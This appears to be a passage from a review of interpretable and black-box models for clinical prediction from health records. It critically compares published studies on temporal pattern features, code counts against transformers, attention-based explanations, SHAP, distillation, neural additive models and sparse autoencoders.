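Novitski, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *All-cause mortality prediction in T2D patients with iTirps*, predicted deaths among older people with type 2 diabetes. They used TIRPs, the patterns of labelled intervals, as features. A single column per pattern can't record when the pattern occurred, so they turned each pattern into a series with one number per time point and gave these series to a deep network.

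Suppose a patient's glucose is high in months 1 and 2, and their creatinine is high in months 4 and 5 and again in months 8 and 9. The pattern "high glucose before high creatinine" then occurs twice, from month 1 to month 5 and from month 1 to month 9. Counting the occurrences that span each month gives a ten-month series of 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.

Networks trained on these series reached an AUROC of 0.82 and outperformed deep networks trained on the raw data. Only the input changed, so this is close to a fair test of the features. The patterns apparently preserved the information the networks could use, and they may have made a sparse, mixed record easier to learn from. But the model is still a black box, so the result doesn't show that a simple model would do as well.

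The team also tested whether fewer patterns would work better, this time in people with both diabetes and chronic kidney disease (Novitski, Cohen and colleagues, 2022, *Temporal patterns selection for All-Cause Mortality prediction in T2D with ANNs*). They ranked each pattern by how much its frequency, recurrence and average duration differed between patients who died and survivors, then removed patterns that closely matched others. Networks given the remaining patterns outperformed both those given all the patterns and those given raw data. Batal and colleagues found that removing redundant patterns reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas here it improved accuracy. However, the ranking uses the outcome, so the improvement is reliable only if the team ranked the patterns using training patients alone.

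### Transitive patterns in COVID-19

Estiri, Strasser and Murphy (2021), in *Individualized prediction of COVID-19 adverse outcomes with MLHO*, used ordered pairs of codes to predict how ill people would become with COVID-19. They studied more than 13,400 Mass General Brigham patients who tested positive between March and September 2020. They excluded records from the two weeks before the test to keep early signs of the infection out of the model.

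Mining produced about 160 million ordered pairs and 60,000 single codes. Selection reduced these to about 1,400 pairs and 900 codes, which went into boosted trees. The AUROCs were:

| Features | Death | Intensive care | Ventilation | Hospital admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and ethnicity | 0.888 | 0.756 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Codes and ordered pairs | 0.865 | 0.784 | 0.748 | 0.777 |
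| Both | 0.914 | 0.805 | 0.795 | 0.800 |

The score of 0.914 for death depends mostly on age. The patients were 51 on average, but those who died were 78. Four demographic variables alone scored 0.888, so the medical history added only 0.026. It added more for hospital admission (0.064). It also improved calibration, as models that used only demographics gave unreliable risk estimates for death, intensive care and ventilation.

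The results don't show whether the order of events helped, because the models always used the codes and the pairs together. They also don't include a comparison with a neural network. After age, the top predictor of intensive care was an electrocardiogram followed by liquid paracetamol in hospital. This predictor is easy to interpret, but it probably reflects how much hospital care a person had already received. The scores may also be slightly too high, because feature selection and final testing both used repeated random splits of the same patients.

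### Heart disease

*Sequential Pattern Mining to Predict Medical In-Hospital Mortality from Administrative Data* covers 4,871 people in France with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. All were over 45 and had at least four hospital stays for cardiovascular disease between 2009 and 2014. Of these patients, 668 died in hospital. The researchers mined patterns in either diagnosis codes or the administrative groups that hospitals assign to each stay. They did this separately for subgroups defined by age, sex and number of stays.

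They measured how similar a patient's whole sequence was to each pattern, instead of recording whether the patient had the pattern. One measure, edit distance, counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. A patient with chest pain, then a heart attack, then angina is one deletion away from the pattern "chest pain, then angina". Dividing that one change by the three events in the longer sequence gives a distance of 1/3, or a similarity of 0.67. This lets the model use near matches, but "67% similar to chest pain followed by angina" is harder to interpret than a yes or no.

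On 1,626 patients held out for testing, the AUROC ranged across subgroups from 0.57 to 0.91 with diagnosis codes and from 0.65 to 0.99 with the administrative groups. The best results came from small subgroups, where chance has the most influence. Leakage is also possible, because each sequence covers all of a patient's cardiovascular stays in the six years. This apparently includes the stay in which the patient died, so the codes may describe the fatal illness. The study didn't train a model on the raw sequences, but support vector machines, neural networks and logistic regression performed about equally well, which suggests that a black-box model adds little when trained on these features.

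*The Price of Explainability in Machine Learning Models for 100-Day Readmission Prediction* (Soliman, 2023) compared readable features with a raw sequence of codes for people with heart failure. The data covered 15,612 hospital admissions in the Swedish region of Halland, 36% of which led to an unplanned readmission within 100 days. Boosted trees (CatBoost) used features that clinicians helped to choose, including laboratory results grouped as low, normal or high, emergency visits in the last six months and days in hospital over five years. An LSTM used the codes from the current admission and the four before it. The study also tested LACE, a published score based on length of stay, urgency of admission, other illnesses and emergency visits.

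Soliman tested the models on 1,812 admissions from the last four months of 2019:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two | Reported AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost on readable features | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.665 | 0.66 |
| LSTM on raw admissions | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.655 | 0.65 |
| LACE score | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.565 | 0.56 |

CatBoost and the LSTM are practically tied, but the last two columns suggest that the study calculated AUROC from yes-or-no predictions instead of risks. An AUROC calculated that way is exactly the average of sensitivity and specificity, and all three reported AUROCs match that average, as do the three from cross-validation. If so, the study compares each model at a single threshold, and the true AUROCs are probably higher. LACE's AUROC may be the most understated, because the study counted only scores of 10 or more as high risk.

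The two main models also used different data. CatBoost's features drew on the patient's full history, including primary care, while the LSTM used only five admissions. Soliman concludes that transparency doesn't necessarily reduce performance. The study supports this for readable features but not for readable models, because CatBoost combines many trees and needed SHAP to explain its predictions.

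*Interpretable Machine Learning Prediction of Drug-Induced QT Prolongation* (Simon, Trinkley and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger gap. The QT interval on an electrocardiogram shows how long the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover. Some drugs lengthen it, which can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The study followed 35,639 hospital patients who received at least one of 39 such drugs. The outcome was a corrected QT interval above 500 milliseconds, and the predictors were more than 22,000 diagnoses and medications on record when the patient received the drug.

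Simon and colleagues built their readable model by sorting patients into four clusters and estimating the risk of each drug or drug class within each cluster. Its AUROC was 0.65, against 0.78 for a six-layer neural network, although calibration was similar. A large loss isn't surprising, because reducing 22,000 predictors to four clusters merges many patients whose risks differ. A regression with 20 or 30 well-chosen predictors would be a stronger readable comparison. None of the predictors described a trend or a sequence, so the gap of 0.13 measures the accuracy lost to coarse grouping, not to readable temporal features.

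The clusters also show how a readable result can mislead. Among patients who weren't critically ill and had no cardiovascular disease, the nausea drug ondansetron was associated with a lower risk. Everyone in the study received at least one drug linked to long QT, so ondansetron may only be safer than the others, and the result doesn't mean that it protects the heart.

### Counts of codes against large transformers

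In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) tested simple counts on eight prediction tasks from EHRSHOT, the Stanford dataset. They grouped diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories, such as "ischaemic heart diseases", and counted each category separately for the past year and for all earlier years. They fed the resulting 776 features to boosted trees (LightGBM) or to TabPFN, the transformer for tables.

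One rival was the pre-trained transformer CLMBR. It turned each patient's sequence of codes into a list of numbers, which also went into LightGBM or TabPFN. In the other rival, a language model summarised the record in words and a smaller text model predicted the outcome from the summary. The AUROCs below are for each patient's earliest eligible hospital visit, using the best version of each approach:

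| Outcome | Counts | CLMBR | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.816 | 0.795 | 0.811 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.844 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.741 | 0.696 | 0.776 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| High blood pressure | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.682 |
| Heart attack | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.770 |
| High blood lipids | 0.732 | 0.707 | 0.713 |
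| Lupus | 0.704 | 0.719 | 0.837 |

Counts had a higher AUROC than CLMBR on seven of the eight tasks and a higher AUPRC on all eight. When the researchers used each patient's latest visit instead, counts did better on five of seven tasks, with the largest lead for pancreatic cancer (0.896 against 0.816). The language models performed about as well as the counts. Their largest lead was for lupus, but it is uncertain because only about 100 patients in the cohort had the diagnosis and the counts had a higher AUPRC (0.118 against 0.093). The language models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

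Grouping the codes made the count-based model more accurate on every task. A group such as "Ischaemic heart diseases" is easier to read than a long list of separate codes, and it gives the model more patients per feature to learn from.

The two time windows represent time very simply, but they may have been enough for these tasks. In the four tasks for which the paper shows the most influential features, the top five all came from the past year. However, the benchmark used only diagnoses and drugs, and trends probably matter more for laboratory results.

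CLMBR's scores vary surprisingly widely between setups. For pancreatic cancer, it scored 0.800 in this study with LightGBM as the final step and 0.859 with TabPFN. The cross-representation benchmark in the previous section reported 0.706 for the same transformer, also on EHRSHOT. Differences in which visits the researchers included may explain part of this. Still, a spread of 0.15 is large enough that CLMBR can beat the same counts in one study and lose to them in another.

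*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for a transformer called BERT-LER. The team first trained it on records from about half of a database of 75 million patients, then tested it on other people with mild to moderate asthma. Two tasks involved patients whose asthma was controlled. One was to predict who would lose control within a year, and the other was to predict whether they would stay controlled, develop symptoms or have an exacerbation (a serious attack). The third task was to predict exacerbations in patients who already had symptoms.

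The table compares BERT-LER with three models that had the same information about laboratory results. RETAIN is an older recurrent network designed to be easier to interpret.

| Model | Uses order of events | Pre-trained | Loss of control | Three-way | Exacerbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-LER | Yes | Yes | 0.682 | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| XGBoost on counts | No | No | 0.647 | 0.656 | 0.688 |
| Logistic regression on counts | No | No | 0.594 | 0.603 | 0.666 |
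| RETAIN | Yes | No | 0.593 | 0.544 | 0.650 |

BERT-LER scored 0.011 to 0.036 higher than XGBoost. XGBoost's counts had no time windows, so an asthma attack last month counted the same as one at the start of the record. A fairer test would add them. The order of events alone doesn't explain BERT-LER's lead, because RETAIN also used it and did worse than XGBoost on every task. BERT-LER's pre-training on tens of millions of patients may be the more important advantage.

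On EHRSHOT, Du and colleagues compared BERT-LER only with other neural networks, so their results can't show whether it beats count-based features. When they removed laboratory values but kept the record of which tests staff had ordered, the AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.698 for predicting low sodium and from 0.910 to 0.787 for predicting anaemia. A readable feature set that records only which tests took place would lose similar information, but a feature such as "latest sodium result" is also readable and would keep much of it.

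Two large pre-trained models, MOTOR and CEHR-GPT, also outperformed XGBoost and logistic regression in *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), which covers 26 types of cancer. Their predictions three years before diagnosis were better than XGBoost's one year before. But that XGBoost model used only diagnoses, so the comparison overstates what the transformers gain from their design.

*Explainable AI for Infection Prevention and Control* (Pham, Mai and colleagues, 2025) predicted which patients in an Irish hospital would acquire a group of antibiotic-resistant gut bacteria, as well as deaths, readmissions and length of stay. The records lacked precise time stamps, so the researchers summarised each patient's past as totals, such as the number of earlier admissions and ward transfers, rather than as a detailed sequence. TabTransformer, a transformer for tables, outperformed the baselines,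 which included boosted trees, on several of the tasks. However, the neural networks also received numerical representations of what each diagnosis code means, while the boosted trees received only code frequencies and summary statistics. The advantage may therefore come from the extra information, the model itself or both.

### Laboratory trends in cancer

In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the value of timing. They trained a transformer on 2.8 million routine blood test results from 3,905 people in Munich with multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) or ovarian cancer. The model predicted which of 162 diagnoses each patient would receive over the next two years. The researchers then combined the diagnoses into eight groups and tested the model on 390 other patients.

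For each of 39 blood tests, the researchers divided all values into ten equal-sized groups and counted how many of each patient's results fell into each group. The baselines, XGBoost and logistic regression, used these counts as inputs.

| Outcome | Transformer | Better baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myelodysplastic syndromes | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Fungal infections | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
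| Cardiovascular disease | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Death | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Bacterial infections | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Metastatic disease | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Kidney disease | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |

These baselines contain no real temporal features. A patient whose haemoglobin falls from 12 to 11, 10 and 9 g/dL has the same counts as one whose haemoglobin rises from 9 to 12 through the same values. A slope would distinguish them, at −1 and +1 g/dL per test. The comparison can therefore show that order and timing carry information, but not that a transformer is needed to use it.

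The largest gap is for myelodysplastic syndromes, in which the bone marrow gradually stops making enough healthy blood cells. Lübberstedt and colleagues suggest that the transformer gained most here because blood counts fall slowly over time. A slope can capture this kind of change. For kidney disease, where timing added nothing, recent levels of the standard kidney measures may already be enough. The paper acknowledges another possibility, that the counts capture whatever signal there is equally well.

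Some of the gaps may not be due to timing. The test set had only 21 cases of myelodysplastic syndromes, so by a standard formula the transformer's AUROC of 0.71 has a standard error of about 0.06. The model scored 0.93 in patients with ovarian cancer and 0.50, no better than chance, in those with myeloma. The transformer also averaged the predictions of five separately trained models, and without this step its typical AUROC fell by 0.037, about as much as its lead in predicting death and diabetes. If each baseline was a single model, averaging could explain much of those two gaps. Calibration was nearly the same for all three types of model after a standard correction.

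### Signals from wearables

Wearable sensors produce far denser data than blood tests, so theory predicts a larger advantage for black-box models. Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring*, tested two tasks with a wristband that measures heart rate, skin temperature and sweating. (For seizures, some patients wore it on the ankle, and the models also used movement data.)

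In the first task, 14 volunteers lay still for seven and a half minutes and did a stepping exercise for another seven and a half. The models had to tell which activity each 30-second segment came from. The second task was to recognise epileptic seizures in one-minute segments from 37 patients, who had 61 seizures in total. In both tasks, about half the segments came from each class, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

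| Model | Input | Resting or stepping | Seizure or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (activity) or transformer (seizures) | Raw signal | 99.0% | 87.8% |
| Small neural network | Mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation | 95.4% | 82.6% |
| Linear model | Average of each interpretable component | 81.1% | 63.6% |

The paper's discussion gives slightly different seizure results, 87.4% for the transformer and 83.4% for the small network. The gap is 4.0 percentage points using these figures and 5.2 using the others. In the activity task, the gap is 3.6 points.

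Much of the linear model's poor performance may come from its features. Kuschel and colleagues split each signal into meaningful parts, such as the average heart rate or slow changes in sweating, and then averaged each part over time. But the slow changes in sweating are measured from their own mean, so they should average to zero, which leaves the model no information about them. The small network's summaries keep a signal's range but not whether it rose or fell. In one stepping segment, heart rate rose steadily from 75 to 85 beats per minute. A steady fall from 85 to 75 would have the same mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, so adding a slope would be an obvious next step.

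The raw-signal models may also have had an unfair advantage. The researchers trained each one from five random starting points and kept the best. For the activity task, they describe using the same data to decide when to stop training and to report the results, which tends to inflate scores. With only 14 volunteers, a few people with unusual heart rates could change the ranking.

Both tasks detect an event that is already happening, whereas a risk model forecasts a future one. A seizure changes heart rate and movement while it lasts, so a network can search the signal for that pattern, which may not be present an hour earlier. The balanced seizure data also make the task easier than continuous monitoring. A wristband that checks a new one-minute segment every 30 seconds makes 2,880 checks a day. If it wrongly flagged 12% of normal segments, it would produce about 350 false alarms daily.

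### Features with and without time

Seven of these studies can be ordered by how much their interpretable features record about time. Gaps are in AUROC unless labelled otherwise, and a negative gap means the interpretable features did better.

| Study | Readable features | What they record about time | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novitski, death in diabetes | TIRPs in a deep network | When each pattern occurred | Deep network on raw data | Readable features better |
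| Soliman, readmission | Clinical features in CatBoost | Use of care over set periods | LSTM | −0.01 |
| Gao and Wolpin, eight outcomes | Code counts in LightGBM or TabPFN | Past year or earlier | CLMBR | −0.06 to 0.01 |
| Du, three asthma outcomes | Code counts in XGBoost | Nothing | BERT-LER | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Lübberstedt, eight outcomes | Counts of blood results | Nothing | Transformer | 0 to 0.11 |
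| Simon, long QT | Four patient clusters | Nothing | Six-layer network | 0.13 |
| Kuschel, two states | Simple summaries in a small network | Range, but not order | LSTM or transformer | 4 to 5 percentage points |

Models using interpretable features generally matched or beat the black-box model when those features included some timing information, but the black-box model was usually more accurate when they included none. This fits the idea that much of the apparent loss of accuracy from using interpretable features comes from leaving out timing.

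The evidence for this is indirect because the studies also differ in other ways. BERT-LER had been trained on tens of millions of other patients, and the long-QT clusters were extremely coarse. The cross-representation benchmark also contains a counterexample, since counts without any timing beat CLMBR on two of its four tasks. Du and colleagues or Lübberstedt and colleagues could test the idea by giving their baselines slopes, recent changes and the time since the last test. If that closed the gaps, the transformers' advantage would come from timing that readable features can also express.

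Most of these studies still feed the interpretable features into a black-box model. Only two allow a direct comparison between logistic regression and boosted trees on the same features. In the asthma study, with about 20,000 to 50,000 training patients, XGBoost outperformed logistic regression by 0.02 to 0.05. In the cancer study, with about 3,000, logistic regression matched or outperformed XGBoost on seven of the eight outcomes. The theory of estimation error predicts this pattern, but two studies of different diseases can't separate the effect of sample size from that of their other differences.

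## Can a black-box model be made readable without losing accuracy?

Most of the accurate models in the last two sections were black boxes, even when their inputs were readable. Some researchers have tried to make such models readable without losing accuracy by designing the network so that each prediction comes with an explanation. Others have explained a trained network afterward or replaced it with a simpler model that imitates it.

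### Attention weights

Attention is a step in which a network weights each part of its input and adds up the results. Anyone can inspect the weights, so they seem to explain the prediction with no extra work. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) applied attention to health records in *RETAIN*, the recurrent network that did worse than boosted trees in the asthma study.

RETAIN gives every code a fixed list of numbers, e, and adds up the lists for the codes recorded at a visit. Two recurrent networks then process the visits from latest to earliest. One produces a weight α for each visit, and these weights add up to 1. The other produces a list of weights β for the numbers within each visit. Before conversion to a risk, the patient's score is a constant plus one contribution for each code at each visit:

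contribution of code k at visit j = αⱼ × Σ (w × βⱼ × eₖ)

Here w is the list of output weights, and the sum runs over the positions in the lists. Suppose a patient had a code for high blood pressure at an earlier visit, which has a weight of 0.3, and a code for swollen legs at the latest visit, which has a weight of 0.7. If the sums are 1.0 for high blood pressure and 2.0 for swollen legs, the contributions are 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3 and 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.4. Adding a constant of −3 gives a score of −1.3, which corresponds to a risk of 21%.

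This arithmetic is exact, but it treats the weights as fixed. Two opaque networks compute them from the record, so removing a code can change them. Without the blood pressure code, the visit weights might become 0.5 and 0.5, and the score would be −3 + 0.5 × 2.0 = −2, or a 12% risk. Subtracting the code's contribution of 0.3 from the original score would instead give −1.6, or 17%. A clinician can therefore see how the model reached its score but not how the score would change if the record were different.

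Choi and colleagues predicted heart failure with data from Sutter Health, an American health system with records on 263,683 patients. They report that RETAIN was about as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network and significantly better than traditional models. Their logistic regression used only counts of codes over all visits, so it had no information about timing.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the use of attention weights to explain predictions. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested recurrent networks on text, including discharge summaries from MIMIC. On these summaries, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure (how much the prediction changes when an input changes slightly) averaged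 only 0.38 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a negative film review, they moved attention from "waste" to other words, such as "was", and the prediction stayed the same.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace's conclusion depends on how explanation is defined, and that a test has to consider the whole model. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights while holding the rest of the network constant. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks to produce such alternative weights, the weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, which suggests that they weren't as good an explanation as the original weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why developers should use attention to find out which inputs mattered, since other methods exist for that purpose.

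Jain and Wallace found that the correlation on the same summaries rose to between 0.68 and 0.81 in simpler networks that process each word separately and then average. This suggests that the problem comes from the recurrent network. Its internal state at one word already contains information about the neighbouring words, so a weight on that state isn't a weight on the word alone. RETAIN avoids this problem because it applies its weights to numbers that come from a single visit.

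### Attention between variables

Li, Yao and Padman (2025) extended RETAIN's design in *No Black Box Anymore*. They used two years of data from 1,422 people with stage 3 chronic kidney disease to predict who would progress to kidney failure. Their model computes a contribution C for each variable in each three-month period, and a transformer adds a weight A between each pair of periods. They then define the influence of variable i at time t on variable j at a later time t′ as:

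influence = C(t, i) × A(t, t′) × C(t′, j)

If the contributions are 0.4 and 0.3 and the weight between the periods, A, is 0.5, the influence is 0.06. But A is the same for every pair of variables, so any two variables with large contributions will appear to influence each other, even if neither affects the other.

The model's AUROC was 0.95, against 0.93 for both an LSTM and RETAIN. Only 86 patients progressed to kidney failure, and even if all of them were in the test set, an AUROC of 0.93 would have a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the model's lead. The reported accuracy of 94% also doesn't quite match the other scores, since a precision of 0.79 and a sensitivity of 0.60 imply about 97% in a cohort where 6% progressed.

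The explanations also varied between models. Both the new model and RETAIN ranked diabetes as the most important variable, but the new model ranked eGFR, the standard measure of kidney function, sixth and RETAIN ranked it fourteenth. The group averages in the paper imply AUROCs of roughly 0.76 for eGFR alone and 0.57 for diabetes alone. eGFR may rank low partly because the models also received the stage of kidney disease, which doctors determine from eGFR. A clinician who saw only the ranking could still draw the wrong conclusion about what drives the disease.

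*Chain-of-Influence* (Li and Padman, 2025), a follow-up on the same cohort, reported an AUROC of 0.960 for a revised model and 0.955 for a transformer without the added explanations. For predicting death in intensive care, the scores were 0.950 and 0.948. Adding the explanations therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy. But an LSTM scored only 0.700 on the intensive care task, far below the 0.86 to 0.90 that LSTMs reached in the studies described earlier, so at least one baseline was probably poorly trained. Neither paper tested a simple model with readable trends, such as the slope of eGFR.

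### SHAP and other explanations of single predictions

SHAP works with any model and measures how much the prediction changes when a feature is added to different combinations of the others, then takes a weighted average of the changes. Suppose a patient's risk would be 10% with normal blood pressure and lactate, 20% with only low pressure, 30% with only high lactate and 60% with both. Low pressure adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 20 points. High lactate adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30. The two values add up to the full increase of 50 points.

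With two features, SHAP has four combinations to check. A record with 17 variables over 48 hours has 816 values and 2⁸¹⁶ combinations, so the software can test only a sample. The result is also hard to interpret. SHAP might attribute most of a risk to the creatinine values at hours 12, 24 and 36, but a clinician couldn't tell whether the model had responded to a high level or a rise. Kuschel and colleagues make this criticism of methods that highlight parts of a time series, because they show which region is important but not what in it matters.

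Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six explanation methods in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They trained three neural networks on MIMIC-IV to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. They tested each explanation by removing features. Suppose the predicted risk is 60%. If removing the features that the method marked as important lowers the risk to 20%, the explanation scores 0.40 for comprehensiveness. If removing the other features instead lowers it only to 55%, the explanation scores 0.05 for sufficiency, where lower is better. The combined score is 0.40 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.38.

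The table gives the number of combinations of network and task in which each method beat random highlighting. Only two of the three networks used attention, so the attention method has six combinations instead of nine.

| Method | How it measures importance | Beat random highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | Combines attention weights with gradients | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a reference input and the patient's | 9 of 9 |
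| SHAP | Averages over combinations of features | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | Adjusts gradients for the way attention layers compensate for changes | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | Passes differences from a reference input back through the layers | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | Fits a linear model to small variations of the patient's record | 6 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention beat SHAP in five of six combinations and integrated gradients in four of six. The study didn't test attention weights alone, so it supports attention only when combined with gradients and doesn't contradict Jain and Wallace. *CVTA* (2026) tested the weights directly in an attention model for irregular time series. Masking the three variables with the most weight increased the model's mean squared error by 0.042, and the paper presents this as evidence that the weights are faithful. Masking three random variables might also increase the error,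 so that comparison is necessary to interpret the result.

Fan and colleagues estimate that SHAP would need 300 hours to explain the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality task, which they call computationally infeasible. By their figures, gradient-weighted attention would need about three hours. SHAP is therefore too slow for auditing a whole hospital's predictions, but at about eight seconds per patient it would be acceptable at the bedside.

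They also report that adding attention to a recurrent network called StageNet didn't harm its predictions. Its AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.944 for death and from 0.860 to 0.845 for ketoacidosis, while AUPRC rose slightly for death and hardly changed for ketoacidosis. The study gives no confidence intervals, so a small loss is possible. Explaining an existing network afterward can't reduce its accuracy, because the network stays the same, but Rudin's objection that the explanation can't be completely faithful still applies.

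### Copying a network into trees or rules

Distillation trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to reproduce a network's predictions. Suppose two patients both survived, but the network gave one a 5% risk of death and the other 45%. Training the tree on those predictions instead of the outcomes replaces a label of 0 for both patients with 0.05 and 0.45, which gives the tree more information about how they differ.

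Zhengping Che and colleagues applied this approach to intensive care in 2015 and called it "mimic learning". They trained deep networks on the records of children with acute lung injury, then fitted gradient-boosted trees to the networks' predictions. They reported that the trees predicted outcomes as well as the networks did.

A hospital can use the copy and discard the network, so it doesn't matter whether the copy explains the network faithfully. But boosted trees are also a black box. A readable copy would have to be a small tree or a short list of rules, which may not be able to reproduce the network. The ten length-of-stay rules described in the section on intensive care came close to this goal, but they came from boosted trees, which already consist of yes-or-no conditions, unlike a recurrent network. Distillation also still depends on good temporal features. If the network responds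 to a rise in creatinine and the tree receives only the latest value, the tree can't copy that response.

### One risk curve per variable

An additive model computes a separate score for each variable and adds up the scores. In logistic regression, each score follows a straight line. A neural additive model replaces the line with a curve that a small network learns. Because each curve depends on only one variable, plots of the curves show exactly how the model computes its predictions.

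Peroni, Kurban and colleagues (2022), in *Extending the Neural Additive Model for Survival Analysis with EHR Data*, adapted this approach to predicting when an event will happen. Their fullest version calculates a patient's relative risk, on a log scale, as:

Σ fᵢ(xᵢ, t) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢ is a small network for one variable, and t is the time since follow-up began. A variable's effect can therefore change over time, so a tumour marker can raise the risk in the first year but not in the eighth. The second sum covers at most five pairs of variables, each of which a person can view as a heat map. The scores below are c-indexes. Linear Cox is the standard regression for the time until an event, and DeepSurv is a neural network.

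| Dataset | Linear Cox | Additive model | DeepSurv | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (METABRIC) | 0.635 | 0.661 | 0.650 | 0.647 |
| Breast cancer (GBSG) | 0.663 | 0.683 | 0.672 | 0.675 |
| Seriously ill inpatients (SUPPORT) | 0.570 | 0.622 | 0.610 | 0.620 |
| Stomach cancer (Seoul) | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.765 |
| Heart attack (WHAS) | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0.809 | 0.870 |

The additive model matched or beat both black boxes on four of the five datasets. The exception was the heart attack data, which contain duplicate records. Peroni and colleagues suspect that the black boxes memorised patients who appeared in both the training and test sets. The additive model had one advantage, because the black boxes assumed that each variable's relative effect stays constant over time. In the stomach cancer data, linear regression did as well as every other model, so the black boxes offered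 no gain in accuracy there.

The curves made it easy to see that higher salt intake, oddly, appeared to protect against stomach cancer. Peroni and colleagues suggest that people with stomach problems may eat less salt, or that patients reported their intake inaccurately.

The main limitation here is that t measures follow-up time, not the patient's history. The model receives one value per variable, so it can't account for a rise in creatinine before that value was taken. Researchers could add slopes and durations as variables, each with its own curve. This would combine readable temporal features with a flexible, readable model, but Peroni and colleagues didn't test it.

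### Training a transformer on mined patterns

In *Sequential pattern transformer (SPT)*, Assadi Shalmani, Khani and colleagues (2026) trained a network on mined patterns instead of individual patients. They applied PrefixSpan to the hospital diagnoses of 258,460 people with type 2 diabetes in Maryland and found 95,630 sequences that each occurred in at least 1,000 patients. They then trained a transformer on these sequences to predict the next diagnosis from 225 categories. Novitski and colleagues also used mined patterns in their deep networks, but as features of each patient.

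The readable result is a branching map of likely next diagnoses. In one branch, diabetes with complications leads to chronic kidney disease (22.5% probability), followed by coronary artery disease (39.4%) and acute kidney failure (19.3%). The transformer itself is still a black box, and the researchers used SHAP to explain individual predictions.

The correct diagnosis was among the transformer's five most likely in 85.78% of cases, compared with 71.47% for an LSTM. These figures probably don't measure accuracy on real patients, because the test items appear to be mined patterns. The paper refers to 19,126 test patients, but the training, validation and test sets add up to exactly 95,630, the number of patterns mined. Every shorter sequence inside a frequent pattern is also frequent, so a test pattern such as "high blood pressure, kidney disease, heart failure" could be part of a longer training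 pattern. The model could then score well by recalling it.

Assadi Shalmani and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on MIMIC-IV and report that the correct diagnosis ranked first in 60.61% of cases, in the top three in 90.91% and in the top five in 96.97%. These percentages equal 20, 30 and 32 out of 33, so the test may have contained as few as 33 predictions. They didn't train a transformer on the patients' full histories, so their results can't show whether the patterns raised or lowered accuracy.

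### Splitting a network's internal state

Each number in a neural network's internal state usually helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these concepts. It converts the internal state into a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original state from the few nonzero ones.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*. Their transformer for health records has an internal state of 384 numbers, which a sparse autoencoder converted into 3,072 features with only 16 active at a time. People can name a feature from the events that activate it. One feature responded most strongly to sedatives, opioids and the anaesthetic propofol, a typical combination for patients on a ventilator.

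To measure the cost in accuracy, Sainsbury and colleagues averaged each patient's features and used them in a logistic regression to predict death. They did the same with the original internal state, and also tested simple counts of events. The AUROCs were:

| Dataset and observation window | Sparse features | Internal state | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
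| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT (outpatients), one year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

On eICU, the loss of 0.009 is well within the confidence intervals. On the other two datasets, the sparse features lost 0.078 and 0.103 and did worse than event counts, which are already readable. The INSPECT result is less certain because it is based on only 41 deaths.

Without the 48-hour limit, the readable version would have appeared more accurate. When the models received data from the whole stay, the sparse features had an AUROC of 0.997 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.975 for the internal state. Records from the end of a stay can include events, such as orders for comfort care, that reveal that the patient is dying.

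The features are also unstable. When the team trained the autoencoder three times from different random starting points, only 21% of the features matched across all runs. And a regression on 3,072 features is far too large to read, even if every feature had a good name.

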